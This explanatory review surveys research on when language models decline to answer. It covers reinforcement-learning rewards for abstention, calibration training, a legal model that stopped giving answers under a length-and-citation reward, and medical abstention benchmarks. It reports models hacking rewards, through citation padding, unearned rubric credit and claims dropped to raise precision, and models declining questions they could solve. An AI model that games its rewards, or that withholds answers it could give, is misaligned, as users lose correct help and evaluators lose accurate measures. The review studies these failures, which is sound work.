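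A reading may even reflect the words a model is about to write rather than its reason for writing them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a detector separated refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B by picking up the phrase "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", which began nearly all the refusals.

An evaluator who suspects that a model is withholding ability most needs to know whether its answer would be right. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict this from the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. Given one right and one wrong answer, their best predictor ranked the right one higher only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Forcing the model to answer is cruder, but it tests the ability directly.

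## Reinforcement learning that gives credit for "I don't know"

Prompts, answer options and internal readings all leave a trained model unchanged, but developers can also change the training that produced its habits. Reasoning models usually learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong guess therefore scores the same as "I don't know", as it does on most benchmarks.

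A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times, then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this affects abstention when the reward depends only on whether the reply is right. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, every reply has the same score and nothing changes. If one reply is right, the abstentions fall below the average along with the errors. Training with this reward can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely, and when the researchers trained a model this way, it almost stopped abstaining.

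*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in published models. It used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unstated weight. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite final answer anyway.

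The 24% figure is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of other models. Tulu 3 is a more direct test because its developers published a version from each stage of training. On most kinds of question, abstention rose while the model learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning with an automatic checker.

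A later paper, *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), also found that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, declined less often than DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built on the same base model. On three sets of unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 52%, 9% and 64%, compared with 58%, 31% and 72% for DeepSeek-V3. All these models are much older than the leading ones of late 2026, which differ so widely in how often they decline that the 24% figure is a poor guide to any of them.

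### How credit for declining can stop a model from learning

The obvious remedy is to give 1 point for success, c points for declining and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. The correctness threshold is then c, so a model with a fixed chance p of being right should decline when p is below c. (Some of the studies below penalize errors instead, which creates the same incentives.)

During training, however, p is supposed to rise. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems now and could learn to solve 60% with practice. At c = 0.3, an attempt earns 0.1 on average and declining earns 0.3, so training makes the model decline more. If it ends up declining everything, it keeps earning 0.3 per problem, half of the 0.6 it could have earned by learning.

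Once the model has stopped trying, it gets little practice. Let a be the share of problems it attempts and q its success rate on those attempts. Its average reward is

a × q + (1 − a) × c.

When the model attempts every problem, raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the reward. When it attempts 1% of problems, the same improvement adds only 0.001. Successes also become too rare to learn from. With 32 samples per problem, a model that attempts everything initially succeeds about three times per problem, while one with a 1% attempt rate succeeds about once in 31 problems.

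Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a general account of this trap. They call the safe option a fallback, which may be declining a question, undoing a change or handing the task to another model. Let s, f and e be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Standard methods maximize the average reward, s + c × f, by following its gradient, the direction and size of the change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest. The gradient is

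s × G(s) + c × f × G(f),

where G(s) is the average direction that makes successful outputs more likely, and G(f) does the same for fallbacks. Because the three probabilities always add up to 1, the weighted directions for success, fallback and error cancel out. Using that fact to replace the fallback term gives

(1 − c) × s × G(s) − c × e × G(e).

When the model nearly always declines, s and e are both close to zero, and so is the gradient. The gradient is also close to zero when nearly every output is an error. The near-zero gradient explains why a model that has learned to decline keeps doing so. It learned to decline because declining earned more reward than its early attempts to answer.

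Arora and colleagues first tested this on a small network that had to navigate a maze. Reaching the goal within 50 steps counted as success, taking an always-clear passage to a safe square counted as fallback, and hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. They trained the network with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, at several values of c. At 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it kept some successes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it went to the safe square every time. GRPO collapsed in the same way at c = 0.4, the value they tried. Rewarding the network for varying its actions didn't help either method.

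### An objective that keeps the model trying

The researchers' solution, GracefulRL, keeps the three outcomes but maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log s + c × log(1 − e).

The first term rewards success. Because it is logarithmic, doubling s from 0.001 to 0.002 adds as much as doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2. Taking the logarithm also divides the gradient by s, which cancels the factor that had made the push towards success disappear. The second term rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back. At c = 0 only success counts, and as c approaches 1, falling back becomes almost as good as succeeding.

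The new objective also allows more guessing than the reward it replaces. If the model's success rate q on a problem is below c and can't improve, the original reward is highest when the model never attempts the problem, while the new objective is highest when the model attempts it (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. For q = 0.1 and c = 0.3, that is 78%. In practice, training estimates the probabilities from a limited number of tries. When none of them succeeds, the first term drops out and only the pressure to avoid errors remains, so the model can still learn to decline problems far beyond its ability.

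In the maze, GracefulRL produced more successes and fewer errors than the alternatives Arora and colleagues tried, including one that kept c below the network's current success rate. It can still collapse, though. At c = 0.8, it also fell back every time when each update used 16 or 32 tries, but not when each update used 64.

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on mathematics problems. Each problem ended with an instruction that set the value of c, ranging from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" (c = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (c = 0.8). On AIME, a difficult American school competition, raising c from 0 to 0.8 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

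The first instruction works as a forced-answer test, so these figures also show which problems the model declined. It could have solved at most 20.9% of the problems when told to guess, and therefore at most 17.8% when told to be careful. If it declined nothing when told to guess and its other answers stayed the same, it would have got only about 4% of the problems it declined when told to be careful right. That is about 0.74 on Zong and colleagues' measure of abstention quality, where 0 means random. The model was clearly more likely to decline problems it would get wrong, although these were easier to distinguish because most AIME problems were far too hard for it.

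The model still answered too often to maximize its reward. At most 67% of the answers it gave under the careful instruction were right, below the 80% needed for answering to earn as much as declining at c = 0.8. It earned at most 0.76 per problem, while declining every problem would have earned 0.80.

The model's written reasoning sometimes includes a good reason for declining. In one published example, the model calculated the product of two whole numbers as 5/3, noted that this was impossible, and eventually declined. In another, it wrote only that it might need theorems it couldn't recall.

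Ordinary training failed here as it had in the maze. With RLOO at c = 0.4, a smaller Qwen model ended up declining every training problem, while GracefulRL's version solved 21% and declined 58%. Tying the reward for declining to the current success rate caused the opposite failure. The 4B model declined about 30% of problems at first, but almost none after about 850 steps.

In Minesweeper, credit for caution even increased the win rate. The player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, and a game the model survived but didn't finish counted as a fallback. At c = 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely leads to positions from which winning is easier.

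Some of the caution also carried over to other subjects. The mathematics model's F1 score on AbstentionBench rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for the ordinary assistant version of Qwen3-4B. This score falls both when a model answers unanswerable questions and when it declines answerable ones.

### Which questions models learn to decline

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the simple reward but varied r, the score for declining. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so the threshold for answering was (1 + r)/2. The researchers trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The table shows the percentages of questions that each model got right, got wrong and declined after training.

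| r | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, declined | Qwen: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite started declining most questions once the threshold passed its average accuracy, as in the example of the model that solves 10% of problems. Qwen's average was just above the highest threshold, and it never did so. At r = 0.3, Qwen was right on 82% of the questions it answered, so it was at least partly selective about which ones it declined. But the test had only about 100 questions, so each figure could be off by as much as ten points.

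On MATH, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, Granite by contrast hardly ever said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never declined. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning at r = −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone, at r = −0.25, got 66% right and 34% wrong.

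Compared with that version, the one trained on random abstentions gave 31 fewer right answers per hundred and only 8 fewer wrong ones. Its reward favored declining only when its chance of being right was below 25%. Its habit of declining therefore seems to have little to do with its chance of being right. But training on the examples may also have made the model worse at mathematics, and the researchers didn't test this by forcing it to answer the questions it had declined.

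*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −L for an error. Mohamadi, Wang and Li trained a separate Qwen3-1.7B model for each value of L, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model trained with L = 0 got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. The model trained with L = 1 declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and it was right on 95% of those it answered.

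At L = 10, the model came close to declining everything, then learned to answer most of the easy puzzles. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. At L = 20, the model declined everything and continued to do so. Declining everything scores 0, but a higher score was possible, since the model trained at L = 10 scored 0.559 per puzzle under a penalty of 20.

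They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder levels of MATH:

| L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

If the first model's answers stand in for forced answers, the L = 1 model would have correctly answered about 16% of the questions it declined, and the L = 10 model about 75%. The L = 10 model was not overcautious if its chance of being right was about 75% on each of those questions, because a threshold of 0.91 requires it to decline them. But the averages can't rule out that it declined some questions it was almost certain to get right.

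Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on all the penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate changed by 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. GracefulRL's single model responded much more strongly to its five instructions. The two studies used different objectives, models and wording, so it is unclear why their results differ.

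In another of their experiments, when the L = 1 model declined a logic puzzle, they asked it again, up to 64 times, until it answered. The share of puzzles it got right rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the share it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, so about four in five of the extra answers were right. The model reasons afresh each time, and a new attempt may succeed where the first failed, so this doesn't mean that it had been withholding those answers. An evaluator who forces an answer by starting a new attempt may therefore overestimate what the model knew when it declined.

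Wei and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that such training teaches a model which questions to decline. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. With retrieved documents, Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% of the questions and got the rest wrong. Models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of these questions and got them wrong.

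They also trained Llama with two other rewards for declining:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5 made the model decline another 9.7 questions per hundred. Right answers fell by 6.1 per hundred and wrong answers by 3.6, so the model would have got about 63% of the newly declined questions right. This is consistent with a model that declines based on its chance of being right, which would newly decline exactly the questions where that chance is between 0.5 and 0.75. The match may be partly luck, since the comparison uses averages from separate training runs.

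The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for declining works best, but they judged all three models by a score that also gives 0 for declining. If declining earns half a point instead, the model trained with a half-point reward scores 51.6 points per hundred questions, against 49.2. A model that declined every question would score 50.

The learned caution transferred unevenly. On MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning, Llama still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so it scored just below a model that declines everything. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it declined only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Another version, trained on examples that said "I don't know" wherever the original model had failed, declined 91.3% of GSM8K, even though the original model solved 83% of it. This version may have lost the ability to solve the problems it declined, since ordinary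 training on example answers had cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%.

### Requiring the model to say what is missing

An explanation can help distinguish a considered abstention from a habit. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question defines x and then asks for x² + y without saying what y is. On such questions, the model earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 if it correctly named what was missing, according to a small language model that compared its explanation with a reference. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. (It could earn a further point on any question for using the required format.)

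After training, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but it also declined 20.4% of them, slightly more than before. When training didn't penalize declining answerable questions, the model declined 36.2% of them.

Another version went through reinforcement learning without first training on examples of good explanations. It declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, almost as many as the full version, but correctly named what was missing in only 8.5%. The explanations are useful because an evaluator who counted only abstentions would have thought the two versions nearly equal.

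This reward teaches a model to recognize defective questions, which is a different skill from judging its own chance of being right. On an answerable question, a wrong answer scores better than declining, so the model does best by guessing even when it has almost no idea. Liang and colleagues did not make the model answer the answerable questions it had declined. But a version trained without unanswerable questions answered almost everything and got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, which suggests that the model trained with them could have solved about half of the answerable questions it declined.

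### Grading a stated confidence

Training can also leave the decision to decline to the model's operator. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposes RLCR, a method in which the model always gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The operator can then withhold answers whose confidence is too low. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. With 70% confidence, a right answer therefore gets a reward of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.7² = −0.49.

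If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

The second part is a penalty that is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. At p = 0.7, a model that states 70% earns an average of 0.49 points, while one that states 100% earns 0.40. The first part grows with p, so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

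The reward has to grade both correctness and confidence. If training graded only confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other ways of grading confidence can still reward this strategy even when right answers earn a point. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

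Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning (62.1% against 63.0%) and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3. Given one right and one wrong answer, the RLCR model was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training. This is direct evidence that the RLCR model's confidence follows its chance of being right, though far from perfectly.

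On six other question sets, the ranking still scored 68%. The average calibration gap was 21 points, smaller than the 46 points after ordinary training but still too large for an operator who set a threshold of 0.75 to count on 75% accuracy. Moon's outside threshold had the same weakness when the questions changed.

Two groups with competing methods also found that RLCR did worse than training the model to decline. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method with one similar to RLCR on MATH. The two scored equally when errors carried no penalty, but theirs scored higher when errors were penalized. Arora and colleagues got more correct answers and fewer errors from GracefulRL than from RLCR. In their RLCR run with the 4B model, accuracy on AIME peaked after about 400 steps and then fell while the confidence scores kept improving. The proof that RLCR rewards both accuracy and honesty describes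 the best possible model, and before reaching that point, training may improve one while worsening the other. Arora and colleagues' 1.7B model ended up using only three confidence levels, 0%, 10% and 20%, which gave an operator few thresholds to choose from.

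## Rewards that never check for an answer: a legal model that stopped committing

Training that gives credit for "I don't know" still gives more credit for a right answer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a reward that didn't depend on whether the answer was right, wrong or missing. The reward was based on the number of citations, legal terms and words in each reply. They measured each count in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped it at three, and gave citations a weight of 1, legal terms 0.7 and words 0.3.

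The questions came from 16 yes/no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and every reply had a limit of 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These are the results on 320 test questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
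| Right answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy, which affected every task and reached zero on nine of them.

A score that subtracts a point for each error would have given little warning. Before training, the model got 160 questions right and 128 wrong, scoring 10 points per hundred questions. Afterwards it got 23 right and 12 wrong, scoring about 3. Sahoo and Shenk logged this kind of score during training, and it stayed near zero while the reward rose. With a penalty of three points per error, the trained model would even look much better than the original, at −4 against −70. Publishing the share of questions answered would show that the model had mostly stopped answering.

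### Whether never answering is the best strategy

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is optimal when a reward counts only surface features. They assume that the model can write equally long, citation-filled text with or without an answer. A model that never answers then scores at least as well as one that answers in the same style. To show that it scores strictly better, they add that a model that answers will sometimes be brief. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average reply in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

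But under that assumption, answering doesn't lower the reward either. The two strategies tie, so the reward wouldn't push the model to drop a line that 90% of replies contained. Training also included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which would favor keeping the line. The step that breaks the tie requires replies with answers to be shorter on average, which contradicts the assumption. That step does show that brief replies score badly, but a model could avoid the low score by writing a long essay and then answering.

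In this experiment, the token limit favors leaving out the answer. The reward for length keeps rising up to about 308 words, but 256 tokens hold only about 200, so the model gains by writing until it reaches the limit. The prompt asked for the answer at the very end, where the limit can cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that their assumption fails here, and argue that this strengthens their result because the tokens in the answer line could have earned length reward. But "Answer: Yes" itself counts as two words, so including it gives up almost no length reward. The main disadvantage of answering is that the model has to end the essay early enough to fit the line in.

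The proof therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its wording suggests. A reward that ignores answers doesn't train a model to keep giving them, but whether the model stops depends on details such as the token limit and where in the response the answer has to appear.

### Declining to commit or running out of room

The training logs suggest that most replies hit the length limit before they were finished. Their average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing or its long essays left no room for the answer. The "strategic abstention" in their subtitle is therefore not established, because a model that was about to write "Answer: Yes" when it hit the limit was not abstaining.

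They say that testing the trained model again with a larger token limit, which requires no new training, would help identify the cause. If the model finishes its essays and then answers, the limit was the cause. If it stops by itself without answering, it has learned not to commit.

The model might also keep writing until it reaches the new limit. In that case, evaluators could add "Answer:" to the end of each essay and let the model complete the line. This would give them a forced answer to all 320 questions and a much better measure of what the model can still do. The existing replies may also contain evidence, since any reply that ended before the 256th token without an answer can't have been cut off.

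The 65.7% accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. It is based on about 35 answers, and its 95% confidence interval, 49% to 79%, includes chance. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, which was one right answer out of five. More than half of the 35 answers also came from two tasks. Given its accuracy on each task, the original model would have gotten 20 or 21 answers right on the same mix of questions, compared with 23, so the apparent improvement is two or three answers. The study also used only one model and one training run.

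In an earlier abstract, Sahoo and Shenk were much more confident. They called the collapse strategic and reported that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were structurally implausible. The full paper corrects this. The plausibility measure had scored every reply without a citation as 0, which lowered the average to 10.7%. All 12 extracted case names passed the check, but it requires only that each party's name have at least three letters, so it can't show whether a case exists.

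Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correctness, which would need a weight above about 2 for a short correct answer to compete with a long essay. They also suggest penalizing missing answers, asking for the answer first, or ending the reward for length before replies reach the limit. A penalty for missing answers would probably bring the answer line back, but without a reward for correctness, the model could avoid the penalty by guessing.

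Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained a version of the same model on Chinese court cases, keeping their correctness rewards and adding one for the share of citations that matched real statutes. Citations rose from 3.18 to 12.46 per reply, because repeating a real citation increases that share. If one of three citations is false, repeating a true one nine more times raises the share from 67% to 92%. The model's score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

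Rewarding a surface feature caused padding here too, but task performance did not collapse. Correctness rewards may have prevented this, although the studies differ too much to be sure. When Hu and colleagues switched off the citation reward once it stopped helping, the model averaged 4.27 citations per reply and its score rose to 0.681.

### Saying less, or saying something safer

A model can also withhold part of an answer. Developers often measure the accuracy of long answers by *factual precision*, the share of claims that are true. An answer with a single true claim has the same precision as one with fifty claims that are all true, so a model can raise its precision by leaving out doubtful claims.

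Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a slightly adjusted version, F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in a reply and F is the number that web searches support. Suppose the model considers adding a claim that has a chance q of being right. The expected reward rises only if

(F + q)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1),

which simplifies to

q > F/(T + 1).

A new claim therefore raises the expected reward only if its probability of being right is higher than the reply's current score. If 18 of 19 claims are right, the score is 0.9, so adding a useful claim that is 80% likely to be right lowers the expected reward, while adding an irrelevant claim that is certain to be right raises it.

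Chen and colleagues saw this in an early experiment. When they asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each of several rewards and compared the results. The detail reward grew with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. The relevance reward added a bonus when a language model preferred the reply to the original model's. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, as a separate judge, preferred the trained model's replies to the original's.

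| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter and less detailed answers, but in this comparison the number of supported claims rose. Their adjustment may be part of the reason, since a reply with a single true claim earns only 0.5. The harm was to relevance instead. Rewarding detail as well improved every factual measure except the count of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o rated the replies lower. Adding the relevance bonus reversed most of that decline and lowered precision by 1.6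 points. Language models made all these judgments, with no human check.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of a model saying less. The reward was 1 if a reference text supported every claim in a reply and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties, including up to 0.2 for a thin answer. If each claim is 90% likely to be right, a reply with fifteen claims has a 21% chance of containing no errors, while one with five has a 59% chance. Cutting ten claims therefore raises the expected reward by 0.38 before penalties, which is more than the maximum penalty of 0.2 for a thin answer.

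This improved the replies on some tasks but not others. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B and are calculated from the published number of claims per reply and the share of those claims that were right.

| Task | Right claims per reply, before and after | Wrong claims per reply, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1, 3.9 | 1.4, 0.3 |
| Biographies from memory | 4.8, 6.1 | 11.8, 1.9 |

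On biographies, the model removed most of its errors and gave slightly more correct information. On document questions, about three-quarters of the claims it dropped were correct, although a good short answer may not have needed all of them.

The evaluation also counted a refusal as fully correct, because a refusal contains no false claims. The share of biography replies without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but the trained model declined about 30% of these questions, so refusals could account for up to about 30 of the 44 points. The researchers tried three ways to keep the replies from getting shorter and found drawbacks to each.

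### Saying more to satisfy a checklist

Rubrics create the opposite incentive. A *rubric* is a weighted list of criteria for replies to a particular prompt, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." A language model grades each reply, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. They used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the grading. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

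| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the model increasingly earned rewards for things it had not done. The grader often gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in unearned rewards on the medical questions.

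The stronger grader reduced these errors but could not make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with that grader, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. The replies nearly tripled in length.

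The weighting of the criteria probably explains much of this. About 90% of the weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The share of "include" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among individual types, safety disclaimers gained most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, followed by mentions of required topics, from 35.0% to 58.4%. The share met among criteria that prohibited particular content fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

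Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure hedging or abstention. The disclaimer figure covers one kind of caveat, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, but a reply can include that advice and still make definite claims. The trained model made more claims overall, including more false ones, so these results are not evidence that rubrics teach models to avoid commitment.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a separate study of clinical consultations, also found that judge models that saw no rubric preferred the model without rubric training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in about two-thirds of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in nearly all.

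Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, repaired the reward by adding a form of precision. They split each reply into units of about a sentence and calculated the share that were both factually correct and needed to meet a criterion. They combined this with the share of criteria met, using a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either figure is low. With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. On medical questions, judges preferred the model trained with the ordinary rubric reward to the original model in 10.6% of comparisons, and the model trained with the repaired reward in 68.0%. The repaired reward also made replies much shorter, though they still met about as many criteria.

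This reward still gives no credit for a well-judged "I don't know" unless the rubric includes a criterion for admitting ignorance. Without one, the reply contains nothing that helps meet the rubric, so its precision and reward are both 0. A poor attempt can't score lower, so the model has the same incentive to guess as it does under a plain accuracy score.

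## Medical questions: too little abstention, and abstention that depends on wording

In medicine, both a wrong answer and a failure to commit can do harm. Someone having a severe asthma attack may die if a chatbot tells them to wait until tomorrow. Telling everyone with a sore throat to see a doctor fills waiting rooms and doesn't help people decide what is urgent.

The right amount of caution depends on how harmful each mistake is. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as sending someone to hospital needlessly, sending the person is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 20. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 people don't need to go. A high rate of needless referrals is therefore weak evidence that a system is avoiding blame. Evaluators can learn more by checking whether its caution rises with the danger.

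In 2022, Google researchers applied selective prediction to medical questions in the work that introduced Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine. They had its parent model, Flan-PaLM, answer each exam question many times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. When agreement fell below a threshold, the system deferred. The more questions it deferred, the more accurate it was on the rest. But the researchers applied the threshold themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would decline the right questions unprompted.

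### Examination questions with a clue removed

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested abstention on medical questions with MedAbstain, a benchmark built from about 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half came from MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions, and half from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question appeared in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative clue, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1 mini chose the clue and rewrote the question without it.

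The table gives results for four models tested on AMBOSS without worked examples or written reasoning. The accuracy figures come from the versions without an abstention option, so they measure accuracy on forced answers.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, clue removed | Declined, original | Declined, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
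| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 43% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 36% | 37% | 45% |

GPT-4.1 never declined to answer, although its accuracy fell by 16 points when the clue was removed. Answering was reasonable on a test, since the prompt specified exactly one correct option, requested the model's best effort and included no penalty, and GPT-4.1 was still right far more often than chance. A doctor missing the same information from a patient's history would ask for it, though.

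The zero abstention rates may also be partly due to a recording error. All four OpenAI models were recorded as never abstaining on AMBOSS in any condition, yet GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy fell from 45% to 40% when the researchers added the option to abstain.

Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, declined 37% of the original questions when it had the option, and its accuracy fell by 11 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have got about 30% of the declined questions right, compared with 54% of those it answered. So it was somewhat selective, but it also gave up many correct answers. Adding four worked examples to the prompt cut its abstention rate on the original questions to 14%.

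### Measuring uncertainty with sets of answers

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty without relying on the model to abstain. They used *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones and adjusts the sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%.

The method starts with calibration questions whose answers are known. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of at least 15% on 90% of them. On a new question, the set then includes every option the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two, but if it gives them 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, the set contains only the first. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. The guarantee that the set contains the right answer 90% of the time is an average over questions like the calibration ones, so it can fail for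 a particular kind of patient or disease.

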